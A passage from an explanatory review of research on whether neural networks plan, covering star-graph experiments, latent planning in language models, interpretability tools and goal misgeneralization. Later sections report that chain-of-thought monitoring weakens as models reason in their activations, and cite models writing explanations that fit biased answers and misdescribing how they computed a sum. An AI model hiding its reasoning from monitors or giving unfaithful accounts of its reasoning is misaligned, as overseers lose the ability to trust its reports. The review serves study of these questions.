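The path could go from node 4 to 8, 5 or 9. Each of these appears in exactly two edges, and nothing shows which one leads to 7. Working backwards from 7 is easier. The only edge that contains 7 is 2–7, the other edge that contains 2 is 8–2, and 8 is next to the start, so the path is 4, 8, 2, 7. The node numbers change from graph to graph, so memorised answers don't help with a new graph.

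Tracing the path back from the target is planning, because it finds the first step by working out which one leads to the goal. It involves almost no search, since there is only ever one edge to follow back. A network could also search by following all three arms outward at once and checking which one ends at 7.

### Following an arm without choosing it

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 star graphs of one shape at a time. The networks learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five, roughly the same as guessing.

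Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the usual way of training a language model, in which the network is given all the correct earlier tokens of an answer when it predicts the next one. To predict the 2 in the example, the network is given the 8 and only has to find the edge 8–2. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put trained networks at the beginning of a random arm, the networks almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the target.

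With the cheat, the network can learn to plan only from predicting the first node, and a partly correct method doesn't improve that prediction. Suppose a path has four steps and the network could use any of ten operations for each step. If only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right first node, getting three steps right is no better than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is an example of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described.

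Frydenlund tested whether the cheat itself prevents learning by asking networks for only the first node. These networks could not cheat, but none learned the task in 11 attempts at each number of arms from two to five. The cheat therefore seems to do harm by letting networks predict the rest of the answer without learning about the path, when predicting those nodes might otherwise have helped them learn it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level results and difficulty learning the first node in isolation.

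The input format also matters. Frydenlund's networks succeeded in every attempt when the input gave the start and target first and then listed each arm's edges in order. When Frydenlund shuffled the edges again, the networks always failed.

### Predicting a later token as well

The networks could learn the task if the answer showed each step of the working. When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path in reverse, from target to start, even small networks trained from scratch solved it, because finding each node only requires following one edge from the previous node.

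Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept the answer in its usual order but trained the network to predict the next two tokens at once. On graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training graphs. After training, the network produced one token at a time and ignored its extra output. It had no more computation available than a network trained in the ordinary way, so the improvement came entirely from what it had learned.

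Huang and colleagues proved how this works in a simplified two-layer transformer on three-node paths. At the start node, the network has to predict the middle node and, as its extra token, the target. The target is already in the input, and the extra output reads from the first layer, so that layer can learn to find the target independently of the second. The second layer only has to find the edge that leads to the target. Under ordinary training, the learning signals for the two layers are entangled, which makes this solution hard to find. The same backward attention pattern appeared in an eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms.

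Predicting several tokens at a time has benefits beyond preventing cheating. Huang and colleagues also tested networks on binary trees, where the path branches at every node, so following the previous node is not enough. Ordinary training improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the network must set each variable to true or false to make a whole formula true, accuracy was 10% with ordinary training and 87% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where the network must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

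### Mixing easy and hard graphs

Networks can also learn to search from ordinary next-step prediction if the training graphs vary in difficulty. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to name the next node on a path through a graph with one-way edges and no loops. They measured a graph's difficulty by how many steps a network has to look ahead to find the goal.

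The look-ahead distance in ordinary random graphs is usually one or two steps. A network trained on 883 million such graphs did badly on those that required more, even at distances that had occasionally appeared in its training data. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which every look-ahead distance from 1 to 20 was equally common and heuristics didn't help. The network trained on it was almost perfect in every test. A network trained only on distances up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

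The network's attention weights control how much information passes between positions. To find out what the network had learned, the researchers changed these weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the node labels and positions in the input to see what information each important weight depended on. This gave them a map of the computation for each of 2,000 graphs.

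Nearly all the maps fitted an algorithm the paper calls path merging. Each node has a record of the nodes reachable from it. In each layer, a node combines its record with that of a node at the record's edge. If A's record extends four steps, as far as E, and E's record extends another four, A's new record extends eight. The range can therefore double with every layer. An untrained network showed no sign of the algorithm.

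Path merging is a search that runs from every node in parallel, and the network learned it by training only on correct next steps. Leela's training data, by contrast, already contained the results of a search. The path-merging network did not always combine the longest available records, which helps explain why it failed at distances beyond 14.

Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and using larger networks did not help. Saparov and colleagues also let networks write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up to try another. This method required fewer layers, but the networks still struggled on larger graphs.

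### One depth at a time

Saparov and colleagues' networks could learn short searches first and then extend them. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed this opportunity by training each network on star graphs of a single depth, which is the number of edges from start to target. The example with nodes 4, 8, 2 and 7 has a depth of 3. Each network had to output only the first node after the start, so it could not cheat or write out intermediate steps. It could succeed only through latent planning, which happens in a network's activations rather than in text.

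Guessing is more likely to succeed with fewer arms, so Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. For accuracy *p* and *k* arms,

skill = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

A skill of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect play. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A network "reached" a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five arm counts between 2 and 10, even if it made many mistakes.

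| Network | Training graphs at each setting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million weights) | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three solved examples in the input) | 7 |

Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned the Qwen models and GPT-4o, meaning they trained these finished language models further. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they gave it examples and switched off its written reasoning. GPT-5.4's result of seven is weaker than it sounds, because at a depth of 6 with ten arms its skill was 0.36, which means it chose correctly about 42% of the time. The result is also for a version from March 2026 and may not hold for later models.

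The small transformer's success at a depth of 3 does not contradict the earlier failures, because the smallest graphs Bachmann and Nagarajan used had a depth of 4. Xu and colleagues' transformer also failed at that depth, even with 32 layers instead of eight. The large language models were much better at handling many arms but only slightly better at handling depth.

Learning usually had two stages. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. In the small transformers that succeeded with several arms, attention moved from the target towards the start over successive layers. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on this pattern, so it only suggests that the networks traced the path backwards.

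Networks could apply a method to deeper graphs than those they could learn it from. Models fine-tuned on graphs of depth 5 still beat guessing at depths of up to 8, but models fine-tuned directly on depths of 6, 7 or 8 never did. On graphs deeper than those in their training, the models often named a node on the correct arm but too far from the start. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. We would expect these errors if the models traced the path back from the target and ran out of steps.

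When Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models to write out the steps, listing the nodes backwards from the target, the models learned to solve graphs with a depth of 20 almost perfectly within about 20 training updates. This training corrects each step separately and gives the model a new forward pass for each step, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed to the improvement.

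### What a network can represent and what training finds

The small transformer could represent a deeper plan than it learned through direct training. Xu and colleagues first trained it to write the whole backward path, then removed one more of the opening steps at each stage of training until only the answer was left. It then solved two-armed graphs with a depth of 6 perfectly in a single forward pass, whereas direct training had not taught it to solve them even at a depth of 4. With three or more arms, the gradual method got the network no further than a depth of 3, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its small size.

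The limits in the table partly reflect the training each model received. GPT-4o received a hundred examples, which are too few to show that it could not learn a depth of 6. The open models received more and also stopped abruptly, which makes the finding more convincing. But they still had far fewer examples than the hundreds of millions that Saparov and colleagues used.

Xu and colleagues argue that a limit on latent planning would help people oversee AI systems. If a model can't make a complicated plan in its activations, it has to write the plan in its chain of thought, where others can read it. But this safeguard depends on how developers train their models. Training on problems of mixed difficulty let a tiny network look at least 12 steps ahead in one forward pass. Huang and colleagues also point out that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use multi-token prediction. General training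 data presumably contains easy and hard problems too, but GPT-5.4 still failed at a depth of 8, so such a mixture does not seem to be enough by itself.

### Examples that are too hard

Training examples that are too hard for a network can make it learn a heuristic even for cases it could have solved exactly. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026, first released in October 2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes, but they hardly ever got the whole graph right when it was made up of two separate chains of ten nodes.

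The networks had learned to rely on how many edges each node has. In a random graph, a path usually connects two nodes that have many edges. This rule fails when the graph consists of two separate groups in which every node has an edge to every other node in its group, because all the nodes have many edges but no path connects the groups.

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and proved that, with *L* layers, it can determine which nodes are connected in any graph where connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ edges apart. If none of its weights are negative, it can't do so for graphs with longer distances. Each layer can join three stretches of path that the network has already found, so the range triples from 3 edges after one layer to 9 after two. Two layers are therefore enough for a ten-node chain, whose ends are nine edges apart.

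Which method the network learns depends on how many training graphs exceed this range. Suppose two nodes are connected by a path of 12 edges. A two-layer network cannot trace the path, but the edge-counting rule may still give the right answer, so training strengthens the rule. In graphs within the network's range, the exact method already finds every connection. The rule adds nothing there and causes mistakes when nodes are not connected, so training weakens it.

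When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with distances above 9, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the chains. In experiments with simplified transformers, including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. Training only on graphs below the limit was harmful, because the networks did not generalise to longer distances.

The connectivity task has no goal or actions, so the exact method for solving it is not planning, although a planner could use it. The result still complicates the argument that harder tasks favour search. Making a task harder weakens its heuristics only if the network can perform the exact computation. If it can't, the added difficulty can make the heuristics more valuable.

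### A proof about learning to search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer to carry out a written depth-first search. One attention head favours edges that lead to unvisited nodes, and another favours going back to the previous node on the route. Both signals grow during training, but the forward signal grows about twice as fast, so the network turns back only when no edge leads to an unvisited node.

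The training examples are all relabelled versions of one small graph, in which the search visits the neighbours of a central node one after another. The trained network can search any directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with loops. However, Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second in advance. They proved that training on carefully chosen data can find the rest of the mechanism, but not that it would find the whole mechanism from random weights.

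They also proved a result about what deeper transformers can represent. For *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, some choice of weights lets the network look

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps ahead before it writes each move. It checks whether any unvisited neighbour can reach the target within the remaining steps and moves there if so. Otherwise it continues its ordinary depth-first search. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, five layers can look 5, and eight layers can look 33.

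Ma and Sojoudi's formula describes possible weights, but it does not imply that training would find them. Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned a method for only three steps. The two designs differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how large the gap can be between what a network could compute and what it learns to compute.

### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

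A partial method doesn't help on star graphs, but it does on many other tasks, and a network can become accurate at those by accumulating rules of thumb. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models completed arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

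The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this shifted the model from the original answer towards the other sum's answer. The components with large effects formed a circuit. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly the model favoured the correct answer on sums that the full model got right. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough.

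Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to the range of one of the inputs or to remainders after division. No neuron has to identify the answer on its own. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of results from 155 to 165, and a third raises the probability of results that end in 8. The only result that all three make more likely is 158.

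Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. The same mechanism explained most of the model's behaviour from early in training, so it did not replace an earlier method.

The network had learned a bag of heuristics, which is more than memorising sums, since each pattern covers many of them, but less than a general procedure like column addition. The difference between such heuristics and an algorithm is partly one of degree, because enough ranges and remainders determine a number exactly. But a neuron that covers results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with results in the thousands, while column addition works for numbers of any length.

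### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven newer models from the Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. The models had to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact method would convert both to the same unit. A rougher method would compare the numbers and the units separately, then weigh the two results. Here the results conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

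The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. Sasaki and colleagues then tested which information best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, the true difference between the quantities explained 69% of the variation, while cues indicating only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit explained 82%. Among close comparisons, where the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the true difference explained 2% and the cues explained 76%.

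They also looked for parts of the activations that represented the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced these with values from other comparisons. This changed the models' answers as predicted more often than replacing representations of the two quantities on a common scale. But replacing the common-scale representations also worked better than chance, so the models contained some of the information that an exact comparison would use.

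The interventions are weaker evidence for rough heuristics than the predictions are. Sasaki and colleagues calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences on a logarithmic scale, which gives the correct comparison. A model that represented both differences precisely and added them would therefore be using an exact method, though in an unusual order. The interventions show that the models handle numbers and units separately, but the evidence for rough cues comes mainly from the pattern of errors. Sasaki and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out other mechanisms, and heuristics may coexist with a more exact computation in the same model.

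The arithmetic and unit conversion studies show that accuracy over a wide range of inputs is poor evidence of a general method when partial cues are available. They don't show that a network could solve a planning task with heuristics alone, because neither task involves choosing actions. Star graphs remove the partial cues, and no network in these experiments solved new ones without some way of connecting the target to the start. This supports the claim that success on such a task requires planning. But training on the task may not produce a planner, because the same architecture can succeed or stay at chance depending on which examples it is trained on and which tokens it has to predict.

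## Do language models plan what they will write?

Ordinary text rarely requires planning the way a star graph does. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, and it can usually make a fair guess from the words so far. But some words depend on words that come later. The article in "an accountant" has to match the noun, and most of the second line of a rhyming couplet has to lead up to its last word. A model that chose the later word first would be better at predicting the earlier ones.

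Training rewards a model only slightly for predicting the noun before it chooses "a" or "an". The error on each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence the correct article is "a" 80% of the time and "an" 20% of the time. A model that uses only these frequencies has an average error of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits per article. A model that has already predicted the noun can reduce this almost to zero. But a wrong article adds to the error only once, because teacher forcing supplies the correct article before the model has to predict the noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. Reinforcement learning may strengthen it, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

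### When is a future word a plan?

Several researchers have looked for planning by decoding future words from a model's activations. In 2025, Dong and colleagues prompted models to write stories and probed their activations for information about what the models would write. Hanna and Ameisen object that such a probe finds at most evidence of a goal, not of reasoning towards it. The same test would find a plan in a model that only counts by twos.

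They therefore define latent planning by two effects that an internal representation of a future word must have. Suppose the input has *n* tokens. In forward planning, the representation makes the model output that word at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. In backward planning, the representation makes the model choose earlier words that prepare for that word.

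A model completing "The capital of Texas" might plan forward without planning backward. It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would show forward planning. But the model can predict the intervening word, "is", without knowing the capital, so it probably isn't planning backward.

These conditions are stricter than decoding but looser than Bush and colleagues' criteria, since they don't require the model to evaluate anything. The model could settle on a future word by association and adjust the words before it. That is look-ahead, because information about a later word affects the present one, but the model need not compare ways of reaching the later word.

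### Settling on "rabbit" before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised this line, writing something sensible and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. To check, they built a substitute for part of the model, replacing the original neurons with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. They then traced which features increased the activity of which others, and tested the resulting diagram by changing the same features in the real model.

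The important activity occurred at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted the final word. They also promoted features that come before comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced that part of the line with a phrase that could lead to "habit".

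Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only when made at the line break.

They then tried "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the inserted target overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line that led to it. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

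The 70% figure measures how well the model writes towards a target that researchers inserted, not how often it sets one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their substitute model lacked the right features or because Haiku sometimes improvises. Their method also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

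"Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so the model had more than one candidate, which is a small step towards search. But nobody has shown that it worked out a line for each word and compared the lines. It may simply have used the word with the stronger association.

### "A" or "an"?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of mechanism in a much simpler task. They used five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is right.

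All five models were good at producing "a" where it was correct, but this is also the commoner article, so a model could do well by always choosing it. The cases that call for "an" are more informative:

| Weights | Correct when the article should be "an" | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Many active in successes, far fewer in failures |
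| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Many active in both |

The smaller models sometimes knew the later word but chose an earlier word that didn't fit it. In another task, the models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number, but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-weight model, the prompt about financial records activates features for "accountant" before the model writes the article. These activate other features that favour "an", which the model then outputs. To test whether such planning features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in examples where a model had succeeded. The probability of the correct article fell, but almost only where that article was "an". In examples where a model had failed, they multiplied the planning features by five, and the probability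 of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying random features did not help. The boost also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, so these models seem to have the later part of the mechanism, which leads from the noun to the article, but often activate the noun's features too weakly to trigger it.

The features for a noun like "accountant" influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features for articles. Some of the influence might be direct, because the vector for "accountant" might happen to resemble the one for "an", so that boosting the noun also boosts the article. Hanna and Ameisen isolated this direct effect by repeating the changes while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features now did harm as often as it helped.

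One could also object that "an accountant" works like a single long word, so choosing "an" just starts it. That is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models use a similar mechanism. The models do seem to really look ahead over two tokens, but this takes very little reasoning about how to reach the noun because they only have to choose between two articles.

### Rhyming without preparing the rhyme

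The Qwen models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The largest of the five produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and a word with at least the same vowel about 80% of the time.

In one example, the opening line ended in "stayed" and the Qwen model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began this line, but about halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and made it attend back to "stayed". This brought forward the sound "-ayed", which led to "laid". The Qwen model mostly retrieved the rhyme shortly before it was needed, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate words ready before its line began.

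Hanna and Ameisen also changed how the models represented the rhyme sound at the end of the opening line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line a model had written with this change and the line it had written originally, removed the last word from both, and steered the model towards the new rhyme in each. If the model had written the changed line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more easily from there, but it did about equally well from both lines.

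This test is harder to pass than the "rabbit" experiment. Many last words can fit a rhyme sound, so knowing only the sound gives a model less to prepare for as it writes the rest of the line. In a few couplets, the larger models did have features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features like these while the models continued simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. This happened more often in larger models, but it depended heavily on how strongly the features were boosted.

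Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models acquire planning piecemeal. In the circuits for both articles and couplets, features for a later word activate features that adjust the words before it, but a model can have one circuit without the other. Which circuits a model learns depends on its size and on how common and important each task is in training. So a model that plans in one task may have learned a mechanism for that task alone.

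The study covers one family of fairly small models, so it provides little evidence about the limits of larger ones. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares language models on similar tasks and reports planning circuits like the one in Haiku, which suggests that the couplet mechanism is not unique to that model.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a more general way to find words that a model represents without writing them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates how much each activation would, on average, increase the chance that the model says a particular word now or later. Let *h* be the residual stream at some layer and token, and *h*′ the residual stream in the last layer at that token or a later one. The lens for that layer is the matrix

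*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*,

where the derivative describes how a small change in *h* alters *h*′, and the average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's final conversion into words gives a ranked list. The logit lens is the same procedure without the multiplication. Averaging over many texts picks out representations that generally make a word available, whatever the model is currently writing.

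Gurnee and colleagues also changed the words they read from the model, by swapping the amounts of two word vectors in an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night" and answered "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the answer. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed "coming" as well as the rhyme, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

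Most of the experiments concern reasoning rather than planned wording. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the unstated intermediate step produced the corresponding new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

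Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging the answers directly, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another example, with two intermediate steps, Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any steps. In the later layers, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. Copying activations between runs confirmed that the same depths mattered to the computation. Lindsey and colleagues had found that such reasoning can exist alongside a shortcut. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway went through "Texas" and another led more directly to "Austin".

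These steps are not plans, since working out how many legs a spider has doesn't involve choosing an action to reach a goal. But a planner must be able to use one result to compute the next, and these models can do that without writing the results down. They can even do it while writing something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think about 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

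Another experiment found something closer to an intention. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and reported that the last result had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to choose again by writing a single letter. Before the model answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases. The model had selected a strategy before it wrote the letter, but the prompt had named both strategies and the choice took only one step.

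Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these reportable representations affect the model's answers more than other activations that carry the same information. They trained probes for the unspoken middle step in 90 questions, and split each probe's direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the expressible part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

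But the lens misses some computation that prepares for later text. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of the number of characters to know when to start a new line. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers instead asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use information about the layout of its text without representing it in a form the lens detects.

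The original lens also detects only single-token words, and its average includes positions that add noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest groups of activations and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Even so, failing to find a plan with such a tool is weaker evidence against planning than finding a plan and changing it is for planning.

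### Solving more without writing

Recent models seem to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in the chain of thought. The update gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly, since people who read only a model's text may miss more of what it does. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

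This makes it risky to assume that limits measured in earlier models, such as GPT-5.4's failure on deeper star graphs, still hold. But it isn't direct evidence of longer latent plans. A model could also solve more problems without written reasoning because it has learned more facts, has better heuristics, or can do several steps of arithmetic at once. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need problems that vary how far ahead the model must look, along with interventions like the exchange of "fight" for "light". A chain of thought can also become harder to monitor without any hidden planning, for instance if it leaves out steps that are easy for the model.

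### Does written reasoning count as internal?

A transformer can keep a plan through many forward passes without writing it in the text, because at each token it can draw on its activations at earlier tokens. This is how "rabbit" features that were active only at the line break could affect the seventh word of the next line.

Stored activations do not allow longer chains of computation, though, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, at the current token or previous ones. A chain of unwritten steps therefore cannot be longer than the number of layers. Writing a token removes this limit because the token enters the network again at the first layer, so a model that writes out its reasoning can take as many successive steps as it has room to write.

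When GPT-5.5 solved mazes by listing paths in text, the model and its text together did what a search algorithm does. The model did far worse without the text, so the writing helped produce the solution and didn't just report one the model already had. This search is internal if "the system" includes the text the network writes for itself. Within the network alone, each forward pass may do little more than extend a path by one square or detect that a path has hit a wall. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer, which can carry out a written depth-first search, shows how simple the rule for each step can be.

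It is reasonable either to count the text a model writes as part of the system or to leave it out, depending on the question. There is good reason to include the text when asking whether the system can pursue a goal through unfamiliar obstacles, just as we would let a person use paper when testing whether they can do long division. But we should leave it out when asking whether training made the network itself a planner, because a difficult task can produce a system that plans by writing even though the network never learns to plan more than a few words ahead in its activations.

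Including the text is justified only if the model uses it, and sometimes it doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Internally, one pathway had estimated the sum as about 92, another had computed that the last digit was 5, and the model had combined the two results to get 95.

A model may also choose its answer first and write the reasoning to fit. *What's the plan?* treats this as evidence of implicit planning, citing 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote explanations that justified those answers, so the answer must have influenced the reasoning that supposedly led to it. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the 2025 research, compared such cases with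 the rhyming couplets. In both, the model settles on an ending, either a rhyming word or a result, and finds a line or calculation that leads to it. The written calculation is then the product of a plan in the activations, and someone who checked only whether each step followed from the last could miss that plan.

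## Do networks represent the goals they pursue?

Knowing a network's plan is not enough to identify its goal. If a network plans a route to the corner of a maze where a piece of cheese lies, its goal could be the cheese or the corner. Researchers can distinguish the two by moving the cheese and watching where the network goes. To show that the network represents its goal, they must also redirect the network by editing that representation, since editing the route changes only the means. Nobody has yet run this test on the target squares in Sokoban. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a version of it when researchers replaced "rabbit" with "green" as its planned last word, but that goal lasts for only one line of verse.

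### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for something that training did not reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. It had learned a proxy goal that coincided with the intended one throughout training.

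Another of their agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed at the edge of the screen, which were the ones it had already collected.

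Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that proxy goals can survive training if the situations that expose them are rare enough. Suppose the proxy fails in one level in 1,000, and each level is worth at most 1 point. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.001 points on average, so training for a high average score barely penalises it. The paper also proves that minimising the agent's worst expected regret prevents the problem, because a rare kind of level then matters as much as a common one.

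The CoinRun agent had learned two different proxies. Its training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An actor that pursued the critic's highest estimates would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases the actor ran through it and kept going right. So an agent's internal estimate of value need not represent what the agent pursues.

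"Run right" could also be a heuristic with no represented outcome. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that an agent can learn a proxy goal without it.

Proxy goals can still be surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, and trained 96 of them further on a second target. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent they gave every object a score, and predicted that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

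1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

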